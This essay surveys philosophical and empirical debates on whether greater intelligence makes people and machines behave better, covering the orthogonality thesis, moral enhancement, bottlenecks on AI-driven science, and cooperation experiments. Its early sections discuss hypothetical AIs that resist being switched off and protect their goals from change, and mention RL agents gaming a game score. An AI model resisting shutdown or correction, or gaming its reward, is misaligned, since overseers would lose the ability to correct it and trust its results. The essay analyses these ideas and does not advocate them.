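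Müller and Cannon then imagine a machine that wants only to win at the board game Go. In the usual stories about dangerous AI, such a machine can work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Yet it never concludes that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary, because a machine that can think about banks and bribes to win a board game should also be able to think about whether the game is worth winning.

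The same objection applies to the engineer. To sell her engine she must understand customers, rivals, regulators and the press, so her understanding clearly extends beyond engineering. People do sometimes question their goals on moral grounds, change them, and act on the new ones. It would be odd if someone who understands so much could never ask whether the bonus was worth the deaths.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligent machine could question its goal but doubts that it would change it. Suppose a machine's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and something leads it to consider preserving ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce, and it will usually find that keeping its present goal produces more.

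An agent sometimes has reason to change its final goal. Häggström imagines a stronger machine that threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine adopts the new goal, and promises a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The first machine would then switch because doing so would result in more paperclips. Bostrom gives a more ordinary example, in which an agent makes keeping its promises a final goal because nobody will do business with it otherwise. The engineer might train herself to be honest for the same reason, but only if honesty helped her achieve the goals she already had.

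Häggström also answers the complaint about the arbitrary line. He argues that the Go machine could consider any thought a person can, but would not accept every such thought as true. More intelligence makes people less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. Whether it would make a machine more likely to conclude that killing everyone is bad depends on what "bad" means. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the machine may correctly conclude that killing everyone isn't bad. Häggström also suggests that people's readiness to change their goals may come from confusion about what they want.

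This reply relies heavily on the machine having one fixed goal and judging everything by it. Häggström admits that his argument is somewhat circular here. Few people are like that. An engineer usually wants money, the respect of her colleagues, a good opinion of herself and the welfare of some other people, and she may not know how much each matters to her. When she reflects, one goal can count against another, so Müller and Cannon's argument fits her better than it fits the paperclip machine.

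### Knowing what is right and not caring

In the full article, Dung addresses a stronger form of the hopeful argument, from the philosopher Peter Railton. Railton suggests that a mind may learn to respond to the moral and non-moral features of a situation together, so that neither ability develops fully without the other. He cites evidence that psychopaths also have cognitive deficits. If Railton is right, an engineer who understood people well enough to sell them anything would by default also have learned to notice when she was hurting them.

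Dung replies that an agent can notice something without caring about it. Under the orthogonality thesis, which separates intelligence from final goals, a superintelligence could be the best moral philosopher in the world. It could correctly answer every question about what it ought to do and still have no reason, by its own goals, to do it. Dung compares it to a football player whose only goal is for his team to win. The player has a reason not to let anyone change that goal, because he might then join the other side.

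People do change their final goals, as Müller and Cannon insist. Dung answers first that people's truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. In that case, wanting a bonus and not caring about strangers would not be final goals, and the engineer might well revise them after some thought. His second answer is that humans and machines are very different, so intelligence and final goals might be independent in machines but not in humans. Both answers defend the thesis for AI, which is the case Dung needs. Under either one, more intelligence might still improve how people behave, including the people who build cars.

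The hopeful side can also appeal to two ideas from metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are. Moral realism is the view that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Moral internalism, in its strong form, is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must be motivated to do it. If both are correct and people can know the moral truths, a superintelligence would know what is right and be motivated to do it. Häggström is sceptical of this combination, but concedes that a version strong enough to make a machine act morally would defeat most of his case.

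Both ideas have many supporters. Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41% towards internalism. These figures don't show how many accept both. If the same people answered both questions, the share could be anywhere from about 6% to 41%. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

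Many internalists also hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. An engineer or a machine might be neither. Even in a normal person, a stronger motive can override the moral one. The engineer may feel guilty about the 200 deaths but want the bonus more.

But Dung grants the strong version and argues that it still shouldn't reassure us. He describes the amoralist, a person who understands morality very well, perhaps even teaches it, and is completely unmoved by it. Strong internalists usually accept that such people exist but deny that they are making genuine moral judgements when they talk about what they ought to do. If the engineer publishes an excellent essay on why her engine is wrong and then builds it, a strong internalist will say that she did not really mean the essay, but the city will be just as dirty. Dung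 concludes that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement and does not predict how a clever agent will behave.

Dung finds some positive support for orthogonality in reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems to score as high as they can on a measure their developers choose. Almost any measure will work. Some systems have become very good at collecting points in a video game by moving in circles forever, which is not the purpose of the game. He leaves open whether developers could train a machine with abilities as broad as a person's on such a wide variety of measures.

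A very intelligent agent might still behave well. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways this could happen. Kindness might be useful to the agent, a kind disposition might last as the agent grew more intelligent, or the agent might value human welfare for its own sake. They judge these routes either insufficient or unlikely in a highly intelligent machine unless its designers prepare for them.

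### Cave on the history of the word

Stephen Cave, a philosopher at Cambridge, objects to neutrality for a different reason. In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), he argues that "intelligence" is a value-laden term that people have long used to justify power. Philosophers call such terms thick concepts because they both describe and evaluate. Calling someone "brave", for example, describes and praises her.

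Cave's history begins with Aristotle, who separated cleverness from wisdom but also argued, in the *Politics*, that people with more reason should rule those with less. He used this argument to defend slavery and the rule of men over women. European colonisers later claimed that their superior intellect entitled them to other people's land. In the 19th century Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", thought the poor were poor because they lacked mental ability, and wanted to discourage them from having children. The psychologist Carl Brigham used the results of intelligence tests on American soldiers in the First World War to rank races. He later admitted that his analysis was baseless, but by then it had contributed to much stricter immigration laws.

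Colonial powers treated the conquest of nature as proof of superior intellect, and Cave suspects that this association still makes an "intelligent" technology look like the natural answer to climate change. Critics in the tradition of Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer blame the crisis on the wish to master nature, so they see better tools for mastering it as a continuation of the problem. The promise of a technical solution may also weaken people's motivation to consume less.

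A neutralist can accept this history and reply that it concerns the word "intelligence", not the ability. People have also used claims about physical strength to justify power, yet strength can still be used to rescue people or to rob them. Cave takes no position on the science of intelligence and does not want people to abandon the term. His argument matters more for how a city would treat the engineer. If people call her brilliant and take that as evidence of good judgement about other people's interests, they may let her decide what everyone breathes and ignore a less celebrated mechanic who objects.

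### What the disagreements are about

We can see how much of this dispute is about the word "intelligence" by describing the engineer without it. She predicts accurately, plans well, and can explain why the engine is wrong. She wants the bonus and does not care about strangers.

Aristotle and Bostrom could both accept this description. Aristotle would deny that she is wise and Bostrom would call her intelligent, but both would expect her to act the same way. Müller and Cannon's disagreement with Häggström is also partly about labels, since Häggström counts all reasoning that serves a goal as instrumental, including reasoning about goals. Strong internalists and their opponents can agree that she builds the engine and disagree only about whether she meant what she wrote in her essay.

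Kant thinks an engineer has moral duties regardless of what she wants, while Hume thinks reasoning can't give her a motive she lacks. No measurement will settle this disagreement, but neither philosopher expects her to become kinder by becoming a better engineer.

Socrates and Railton would question whether the description could fit a real person. Socrates would say that she can't really know that the engine is wrong. If he counts something as knowledge only when she acts on it, he has just defined a word. If he means that people who learn the facts usually stop doing harm, he has made a prediction that could be false. Railton's suggestion is also a prediction, about whether anyone can learn to understand people so well without learning to care about them. The hope that people who reflect more become less selfish is a third. Experiments on how intelligent people and machines behave, unlike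 definitions, bear on all three predictions.

### Why neutrality does not help the optimist

When someone blames intelligence for pollution, defenders of technology often reply that intelligence is neutral and that the fault belongs to the people who misused it. That defence is reasonable, but an optimist who uses it can't then call intelligence a force for good when it helps. If an engineer's goals deserve the blame for soot, then the goals of the people who invent filters deserve the credit for removing it.

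More engineering skill can leave a city better or worse off. Suppose a city has ten equally skilled engineers. Seven each design a cheap, dirty engine that adds 100 tons of soot a year, and three each design a filter that removes 100 tons. The city gains a net 400 tons a year. If all ten engineers become twice as effective, it gains 800. If seven were working on filters and three on engines, doubling their effectiveness would instead remove an extra 400 tons a year. If intelligence is morally neutral, nothing about the engineers' skill determines which of these happens.

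An optimist who expects intelligence itself to supply better goals must assume that it isn't morally neutral, or at least that intelligence and good motives go together in practice. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with the second assumption, since it concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible.

The other way to rescue the argument is to add a premise about motives, for example that most people want clean air and will pay for it. Some philosophers, including Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, think people's motives need improving. But the engineer might not have to become a better person. Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price because honesty is good for business. Kant sees no moral worth in this, but a child can buy from the shopkeeper as safely as anyone else. If the city charged her employer enough for every ton of soot,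 the engineer would probably design a clean engine with the same skill and for the same bonus. The people of the city would first have to want clean air enough to impose the charge.

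## The sceptical views: new problems and missing ingredients

Suppose the city does charge for soot, and the engineer designs a clean engine. Some sceptics would still expect trouble, because they think inventive people create new hazards at least as fast as they remove old ones. Others don't object to invention, but would point out that the city got its clean engine by imposing a charge, and that ten more brilliant engineers would have made little difference without it.

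An optimist needs an answer to both complaints. Even if inventors always stayed ahead of new hazards, their inventions might sit unused.

### Smarter and more dangerous

In the IEET essay *If Only We Were Smarter!* (2010), Phil Torres quotes Bostrom and Sandberg's hope for smarter citizens and argues that history counts against it. Early humans with bigger brains than their ancestors made the first stone tools, and the tools improved as brains grew further. Large animals died out as people spread, probably because of both hunting and changes in the climate. By 2010 species were disappearing at an estimated 100 times the natural rate, while average IQ scores in industrialised countries were rising. Torres also cites expert estimates that humanity has a 25% to 50% chance of destroying itself within a century.

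This correlation is weak evidence that intelligence is to blame, because population, wealth and written knowledge all grew over the same period. The philosopher Julian Savulescu, who shares many of Torres's fears, said in a 2013 debate that human minds have not changed in 200,000 years (Harris and Savulescu, *A Debate about Moral Enhancement*, 2015). If he is right, people went from stone axes to hydrogen bombs and vaccines with the same brains, by accumulating knowledge. One reader of Torres's essay also thought the danger of nuclear war was greater in the 1960s and 1970s, when IQ scores were lower.

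Heinberg's *Are We Too Smart for Our Own Good?* (2025) starts with the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, who concluded late in life that high intelligence may be a lethal mutation. In a 1995 debate with the astronomer Carl Sagan, Mayr pointed out that eyes have evolved scores of times but high intelligence only once. He could think of two explanations, that natural selection does not favour high intelligence or that it is extraordinarily hard to acquire. Neither explanation implies that high intelligence kills the species that has it. Heinberg draws that conclusion from what people have done with their intelligence, such as building nuclear weapons, making toxic chemicals, burning fossil fuels and destroying species they depend on. He expects these hazards to threaten industrial civilisation within decades.

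Heinberg's better argument is about which problems people choose to work on. He thinks people rely on their strongest ability, cleverness, so they tackle the problems it suits and put off the rest, which pile up. For global warming, for example, they design machines to capture carbon and markets for trading emissions. He says the real solution is simple, because people need only extract less fossil fuel.

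That solution is simple to state, but people would have to use less energy or get it from somewhere else. Giving up coal costs much less when solar panels are cheap, so cleverness affects how much restraint people need. Heinberg concedes that cleverness "may help at the margins", as when chemists find a harmless substitute for a toxic substance, but an optimist would say that it can help much more than he suggests.

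### A model of the race

A simple model makes this dispute more exact. It is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose that r new problems arrive each year and that people solve a fraction s of the outstanding ones each year. People then solve more problems a year when more are outstanding, so the number outstanding settles at r/s, where they solve problems as fast as new ones arrive. If r is 10 and s is 0.5, that number is 20, and each problem lasts two years on average.

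If greater intelligence doubled both rates, people would solve twice as many problems a year and each would last only a year, but the stock would still be 20. An optimist could cite the extra solutions and a pessimist the extra problems, but life would be no more or less troubled. If intelligence doubled s but raised r by only half, the stock would fall to 15. Torres gives reasons to think that r has risen, and Pinker's figures on American air show people solving particular problems, but we can't tell from either which rate has risen more.

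The model treats all problems as equally bad and leaves out benefits. A society with 20 problems and modern medicine is better off than one with 20 problems and no medicine, so a constant number of problems does not show that intelligence has been useless. It does count against the repair claim, that intelligence would make the problems go away.

Environmental scientists describe a similar race. In the 1970s Paul Ehrlich, who lost the bet with Simon, and John Holdren wrote environmental impact as population × affluence × technology, where affluence is wealth per person and technology is the damage done per unit of wealth. If population grows by 2% in a year and affluence by 4%, damage per unit of wealth must fall by nearly 6% just to keep the total steady. Tomlinson, Torrance and Ripple (2023), in *Scientists' Warning on Technology*, judge that growth in population and affluence has routinely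 outpaced improvements in technology. But that growth has slowed, and they think clean energy and artificial intelligence could soon help technology improve faster than population and affluence grow. Intelligence affects both sides of this race as well, since an invention that cuts the damage per unit of wealth may also make people richer.

### Problems that nobody can solve afterwards

So far the model has assumed that people can eventually solve every problem. If instead a fraction q of new problems causes irreversible harm, and problems arrive independently at a steady rate of r a year, the chance of avoiding irreversible harm for t years is exp(−q·r·t). With 10 new problems a year, of which one in a thousand is irreversible, there would be one irreversible harm per century on average, and the chance of getting through a century without any would be about 37%.

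The solving rate s does not appear in that formula. If greater intelligence doubled r and left q unchanged, the chance would fall from 37% to about 14%, however quickly people solved everything else. Intelligence would also have to halve q to keep the chance at 37%.

If q stays the same, the chance of avoiding irreversible harm for 500 years is less than 1%. But if r stays at 10 and people learn to halve q every 50 years, their chance of avoiding irreversible harm forever is about 49%, which is better than their chance of avoiding it for a single century without that improvement. An optimist can therefore accept that some risk remains, as long as it keeps falling fast enough.

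For some harms, faster solving does lower q. Suppose a polluted lake will be past saving in ten years. If people solve problems at a rate of 0.5 a year, the chance that they fail to save it in time is about 0.7%, and doubling the rate cuts that to roughly 0.005%. But faster solving doesn't help with a disaster that does all its damage in an afternoon. Much therefore depends on how many future harms are slow, like the lake's pollution, and whether people notice them early enough.

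### Persson and Savulescu on the ease of doing harm

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, worry about fast disasters. They argue that human moral psychology evolved when people lived in small groups and had simple tools that could affect only those nearby. A few governments have been able to destroy the world since the middle of the last century, and Persson and Savulescu expect biological weapons and other new technology to give perhaps millions of people that power in this century. Cognitive enhancement (improving people's ability to think) would speed up science and put such weapons within reach sooner. They therefore want researchers to look urgently for biological ways of making people more altruistic and fair, to be used alongside ordinary moral education.

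Persson and Savulescu begin by claiming that it is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by driving into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save that many. They compare a life to a house of cards, which needs nearly all its cards in place to stand and falls if someone removes one. They call the extreme case Ultimate Harm, an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. Nobody could do an equal amount of good, because nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will last forever.

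In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, the British bioethicist Harris (2010) calls this first claim "manifestly absurd". Persson and Savulescu had cited a gunman who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007 and said that almost nobody can save 32 lives so quickly. Harris replies that in 2009 a passenger named Jasper Schuringa jumped on a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board. Someone who raises the alarm in a burning school may save hundreds. Smallpox killed 300 to 500 million people in the twentieth century, and vaccination eradicated it.

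Persson and Savulescu answer that Schuringa could save the passengers only because someone was already trying to kill them, while a driver can find a crowd to run down at any time. The campaign against smallpox took ten years and had to reach every country, but spreading the disease would take much less time and medical knowledge.

They have the stronger argument, since Harris's examples show that people can do good on a large scale, but not that doing so is as easy as doing harm. But an opportunity to do harm matters only if someone takes it, and almost no driver does. The danger is greater when a weapon is so powerful that one user could cause a catastrophe. Suppose that one person in ten million would use a weapon capable of killing most of humanity. If 1,000 people can get hold of it, the chance that at least one of them would use it is about 0.01%. If ten million people can, it is about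 63%.

Harris also points out that reducing malevolence will not eliminate the risk if a single malevolent person is enough, and he doubts that any treatment could reach everyone. The same arithmetic supports his first point. Suppose moral enhancement halved the number of people willing to use the weapon. With ten million people able to get it, the chance that at least one would use it would fall only to about 39%.

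Harris adds that people don't have to be wicked to cause a disaster. He quotes Rees, Deutsch's opponent in the debate on optimism, who warned that a global village will have "global village idiots". Making such people kinder would not make them more careful, but Harris thinks cognitive enhancement might. Persson and Savulescu agree that carelessness is a danger, and say they claimed only that moral enhancement was necessary to remove the danger, not that it would be enough.

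### The cost of waiting

Harris's most practical objection is that people who hold back cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement is ready may wait a very long time, and meanwhile others will die of diseases that faster science could have prevented. Asteroids and new infections are also a threat during that wait. In the model, these natural hazards keep arriving even if invention stops, and some of them may be irreversible. In the 2013 debate, Harris called the acceleration of science the best insurance policy against them.

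Persson and Savulescu reply that Harris has misread them. They had said that scientific progress is worse in one respect, not overall, and they want it to continue because researchers need it to find methods of moral enhancement. They ask why people can't have both cognitive and moral enhancement. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, had already argued that faster science might make moral enhancement possible, and Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, warn that slowing one kind of enhancement could delay the other.

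Persson and Savulescu make a stronger claim elsewhere. They suspect that technological progress has been for the worse overall since weapons first made Ultimate Harm possible, and that it will remain so until people can handle those weapons responsibly. So they are relying on a process that they suspect currently does more harm than good. Their position is consistent, but it makes the order of discoveries very important. A city that gets the antidote ten years before the poison is much safer than one that gets them in the reverse order, even if both end up with the same knowledge.

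The debate also touched on the order of discoveries. Two research teams had altered a strain of bird flu to spread through the air, because they feared it might mutate that way naturally. Harris agreed that terrorists might copy the method. Savulescu said some mistakes will now be so catastrophic that "there will be no learning from them", and suggested that only people with security clearance should see such results. That rule could lower q without making anybody kinder or more intelligent. But someone would have to recognise the dangerous results before publication, and secrecy would also hide them from some of the people who might find a defence.

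Harris fears that a drug that increased sympathy would make him quicker to help someone who fell down in front of him but less aware of people in greater need whom he couldn't see. This matters for pollution because the victims of soot and carbon dioxide mostly live somewhere else, and many are not yet born. Savulescu agreed that people care mainly about those close to them, and gave this as a reason why they handle climate change so badly. Both want people to care about strangers, but Harris thinks this takes more imagination and better reasoning, while Savulescu thinks that altruism itself may need strengthening. If Harris is right, cognitive enhancement could lower q as well as raise s.

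### Marginal returns to intelligence

Other sceptics think that intelligence is often not what people are short of. The clearest account of this idea comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, though he has high hopes for AI. *Machines of Loving Grace* borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns, the extra output from adding a little more of one ingredient. An air force needs planes and pilots, and if it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots won't help much. Amodei suggests thinking about intelligence in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

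Amodei lists five things that can limit what greater intelligence achieves. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells grow and machines run at their own pace, and scientists must often finish one experiment before they can design the next. The second is a lack of data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. The third is complexity, because even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can now. The fourth is human constraints, including laws, habits and governments. The fifth is physical law, which he illustrates with the remark that "pudding does not unstir."

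All five apply to the environment. A new battery may need years of charging before anyone knows how long it lasts. Ecologists lack records of many species, and nobody can forecast the weather for a particular day next year. Removing carbon dioxide from the air requires energy. Amodei's own example of a human constraint is nuclear power, which he, like Pinker, thinks has been held back by regulation and misplaced fear.

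Suppose, for example, that a clean engine takes ten years to develop, four of them spent thinking and six waiting for test results. A team that thinks ten times as fast will finish in 6.4 years, and even infinitely fast thinking can't reduce the total below six.

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, calls the mistake of ignoring the other six years "thinkism". In *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium, he discusses a scenario in which a superhuman AI takes a few hours to work out how proteins fold, orders some by email and has a working nanomachine within days. Kelly says this confuses intelligence with work. He argues that nobody could learn how a cell ages by reading every existing paper and thinking hard, because the necessary data don't exist yet and experiments on living things take "calendar time". In a later post, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he concludes that intelligence is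 necessary but not sufficient, and that imagination and perseverance matter too.

Kelly's example of protein folding turned out to weaken his argument. Finding the structure of one protein with X-rays can take years and cost about $100,000, according to *A new golden age of discovery* (2024). AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has since predicted 200 million structures, which anyone can look up for free. Kelly was partly right, because AlphaFold learned from structures that scientists had spent decades measuring. But once enough measurements existed, computation could replace an enormous number of further experiments, so the calendar time a problem requires is not fixed.

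### More ideas than anyone can test

Scientists now have some experience of what happens when ideas become easy to produce. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes the work of José Penadés, a microbiologist whose team spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads resistance to antibiotics. Before publishing the answer, he gave the problem to the company's Co-Scientist system. Within two days it returned five possible explanations, with his team's ranked first.

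Even the top-ranked explanation still needs testing, and Google DeepMind argues that the gap between proposing ideas and testing them is widening in most fields. Mathematics is the main exception, because a computer can check a proof. In other fields, scientists need laboratory space, equipment and time to test an idea.

Many researchers already have trouble booking enough time in the facilities where they run experiments, and Google DeepMind expects the shortage to get worse as AI increases the number of hypotheses to test. A laboratory that gets ideas faster but tests them at the same speed will just have more ideas waiting to be tested.

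This fits the second kind of scepticism well, but a growing backlog of untested ideas is not necessarily bad. Suppose a laboratory can run 20 experiments a year and 5% of the hypotheses it tests are right, so it makes one discovery a year. If AI supplies hundreds of new hypotheses and helps the scientists pick the best, so that 15% of those they test are right, they will make three discoveries a year, even though the backlog will be much longer.

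A small trial at Stanford suggests this can happen. Gary Peltz was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two candidates himself, and Co-Scientist chose three. His two showed no benefit in tests on live human liver cells, while two of the AI's three blocked the scarring. Five drugs are too few to establish a success rate, but the example shows how better ideas can get more out of the same number of experiments.

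### Speeding up everything else

Amodei replies to the sceptics that most of the limits he describes are firm only in the short run. Intelligent machines could design better instruments, replace slow animal experiments with faster ones on cells, and help improve the clinical trial system. He expects intelligence to be "heavily bottlenecked" at first and then to get around more and more of the obstacles, though never the laws of physics.

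He supports this with the history of biology. He thinks more than half of all progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique. Many of these discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei believes that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. Some readers think even he is too cautious. A commenter in LessWrong's discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, doubts that anyone can confidently rule out ways to speed up or get around most of his bottlenecks.

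Google DeepMind and other companies are already building automated laboratories, and the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million into a national network of them. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI could read health records to find patients for clinical trials, which often struggle to recruit enough. Google DeepMind concedes that automated laboratories suit only some fields and that cell lines will still need time to grow.

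Institutions are harder to speed up safely, because some of their delays serve a purpose. A clinical trial delays good drugs, but it also keeps harmful ones off the market. If regulators approved everything twice as fast by checking half as carefully, people would get more solutions but also more new problems, some of them irreversible. The optimist needs tests that are better as well as shorter, which is a reasonable hope, since an AI that can predict which drugs will work may also learn to predict which will do harm.

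Testing is often not what limits progress on pollution. Tomlinson and colleagues quote a 2012 report from the US National Academies, which found that sustainability "is not, at its root, a technical problem" and would need deep economic, political and cultural changes. An AI could draft a fairer carbon tax or negotiate with every household separately, and this might help a great deal where people disagree because they misunderstand each other. It would help less with a factory owner who fully understands his neighbours' objections but keeps polluting because it is profitable.

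His case also shows how the two kinds of scepticism can reinforce each other. The owner needs nobody's agreement to install a cheaper, dirtier process, so if an AI designs one for him, the damage can start almost at once. To stop him, his neighbours must organise, persuade lawmakers and wait for a court or an inspector. If intelligence speeds up his work more than theirs, new problems will appear faster than people can solve them, even if the AI doesn't favour either side.

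## Whether more intelligent people and machines behave better

Intelligence might reduce pollution in two separate ways. It might make people more considerate, so that a more intelligent factory owner would be more reluctant to poison his neighbours, or it might make people better at working together, so that more intelligent neighbours would find it easier to stop him. Most of the experiments concern the second effect.

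### Cooperation that pays

The usual test of cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The economists Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) had students play it for money in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. If both cooperated, they earned 48 points each, and if both defected, 25 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player 12. So in any single round, a player earned more by defecting, whatever the other player did.

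But after each round there was a 75% chance that the same two players would play another, so a match lasted four rounds on average. Two players who always cooperated could expect 192 points each. A player who defected from the start, and whose partner defected in every later round, could expect only 125. Compared with mutual cooperation, he gained two points in the first round and lost 23 in each later one.

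The researchers first gave the students a test of abstract reasoning, then invited higher and lower scorers to separate sessions, usually without telling them why. At first, both groups cooperated about equally often. After many matches with new partners, the higher scorers cooperated 80% to 90% of the time and the lower scorers about 40%. The lower scorers were more likely to defect right after a round in which both players had cooperated, which gained them two points but ended a profitable arrangement. This looks like the mistake Socrates described, of overvaluing a small gain because it comes first.

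When the chance of another round was only 50%, both groups rarely cooperated, except in one session of higher scorers. This was reasonable because a player who tries cooperating with someone who always defects loses 13 points, so he needs some confidence that his partner will reciprocate. When the chance of another round is 75%, cooperating is the better bet if he thinks his partner is more than about 16% likely to reciprocate, but that threshold rises to 38% when the chance of another round is 50%.

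The gap also disappeared in games where nobody gains by abandoning a good arrangement. In the stag hunt, two players who hunt a stag together earn 48 points each, and one who leaves to catch a hare earns only 25. Both groups soon learned to hunt together and kept doing it.

So intelligence helped students resist a temptation that would have cost them money, but there is little sign that it made them kinder. In a questionnaire afterwards, the two groups were about equally likely to say they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice. Students who scored high on agreeableness, a personality trait that includes trust and altruism, cooperated more from the first round, but most of this difference disappeared as the others gained experience.

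When higher and lower scorers played together, the higher scorers cooperated more and did not exploit the others. This may depend on players not knowing the scores. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues revealed the scores to players, and cooperation fell because higher scorers trusted lower-scoring partners less.

The evidence is more mixed when players don't expect to meet again. *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience* describes an experiment in which people who consistently served their own interests tended to have higher IQs, though they may behave this way only when they expect no later consequences. But Proto and colleagues cite a one-off game in which people with higher scores trusted a stranger with more money and repaid generosity more fully. The second result is more hopeful for pollution, because a polluter and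 the people downwind may never meet.

### Skilled reasoners on climate change

People must agree that pollution is a problem before they can cooperate to reduce it. If they disagree about climate change because the science is hard, those who understand science and numbers should disagree less with one another.

In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10, and tested their knowledge of basic science and skill with numbers. People who scored higher on the tests were very slightly less worried.

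Their values mattered far more. Egalitarians who favoured collective action rated the risk at 7.4 on average, while people who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom rated it at 3.15. Higher scores went with slightly more concern in the first group (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less in the second (−0.12). These correlations are weak, and even in the second group skill accounts for less than 2% of the variation in concern. But the gap between the groups was slightly wider among more skilled people, when it should have been narrower if ignorance caused the disagreement.

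Kahan and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that skilled people are better at finding evidence for what their friends believe and at explaining away the rest. A refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries aloud about the climate may lose his friends, while his opinion has almost no effect on the climate. If he instead reasons his way to their view, he is using his intelligence well in the instrumental sense. But if millions of people do the same, their country can't agree on a policy.

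Later studies have supported part of the finding but cast doubt on the explanation. In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres asked two samples of Americans, totaling 1,709 people, about 17 contentious topics and measured how carefully they reasoned and how open they were to evidence. Among Democrats, better reasoners were more likely to accept global warming, with correlations of 0.30 and 0.40 in the two samples. Among Republicans, there was no clear relationship in the first sample, and better reasoners were somewhat less likely to accept it in the second (−0.16).

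But global warming was unusual. Of the 68 correlations, which covered 17 topics, two parties and two samples, 40 linked better reasoning to agreement with the scientific view and only six linked it to disagreement.

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) challenge the explanation more directly in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They repeated a later experiment by Kahan's group, in which people read a table of results on a political question, such as whether gun control reduces gun deaths. In the original, numerate people lost their advantage when the correct answer went against their politics. In the new experiment, with 2,355 Americans, numerate people were more accurate whether or not the answer suited their side, although people in general were about nine percentage points more likely to answer correctly when it did. The five topics did not include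 climate change.

It therefore looks doubtful that clever people generally use their cleverness to defend their own side. There is better evidence for the more modest finding that knowledge and skill have not brought people together on climate change. *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians* covers 18,995 politicians and citizens in eight countries. People on the far right scored more than two points lower than people on the far left on a seven-point scale of belief in human-caused warming, while education made almost no difference. Politicians, who would have to pass any carbon tax, were more divided than citizens.

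### Scientists and the Nazis

Aaronson bases his hopes on history instead of experiments. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he argues that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, and credits it with helping to abolish slavery and emancipate women. He accepts that a brilliant mind could have terrible goals (the orthogonality thesis), but thinks this combination rarely arises without some effort to separate intelligence from goals.

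His best-known example is Nazi Germany. He writes that the Nazis with doctorates and professorships were mostly "mediocrities", while first-rate colleagues such as the physicist Max Planck and the mathematician David Hilbert despised Hitler's ideology. He names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the few exceptions. He also regards the Second World War as a vast test of the orthogonality thesis, and argues that the more moral side won partly because it attracted more intelligent people.

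Examples of intelligent people behaving badly are also easy to find. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Scientific blinders* (2019) describes the Uranium Club, physicists who tried to build a nuclear reactor for the Nazi state. One of them, Walther Gerlach, assured officials that a politician who possessed such an engine could achieve anything he wanted. Eight of the fifteen men who met at the Wannsee Conference in 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews had doctorates. Otto Rasch, who had two doctorates, commanded the force whose men murdered more than 33,000 Jews at Babi Yar.

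Neither list is strong evidence, because whoever compiles such a list chooses the names. Both could be accurate whether intelligence made people more likely to support Hitler, made them less likely to, or had no effect. To find out, a historian would have to compare rates of support among people who differed in intelligence but were otherwise in similar positions. Nearly half of German doctors joined the Nazi Party, a far higher share than of Germans in general. But this doesn't show that education made them worse, since many had careers to protect and could take the posts of dismissed Jewish colleagues.

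Aaronson also makes his claim harder to test by discounting some of the exceptions. Martin Heidegger, one of the most influential philosophers of the century, was a Nazi, but Aaronson says Heidegger was exactly the sort of philosopher he would have expected to become one. The war is a poor test too, because the winning side included Stalin's Soviet Union. Aaronson's broader claim about education may still be right. A commenter in LessWrong's *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* was surprised that academics believe college makes students more ethical, and sensibly called the idea a hypothesis worth testing.

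### Language models that reason first

Machines are easier to test than historical figures because researchers can have the same model play the same game hundreds of times. They can also compare ordinary language models, which answer at once, with reasoning models, which write out many steps of reasoning before answering.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a public goods game for four players. Each player either keeps some points or puts them into a common pot, which is doubled and shared equally. A player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 back, although the group as a whole gains 100.

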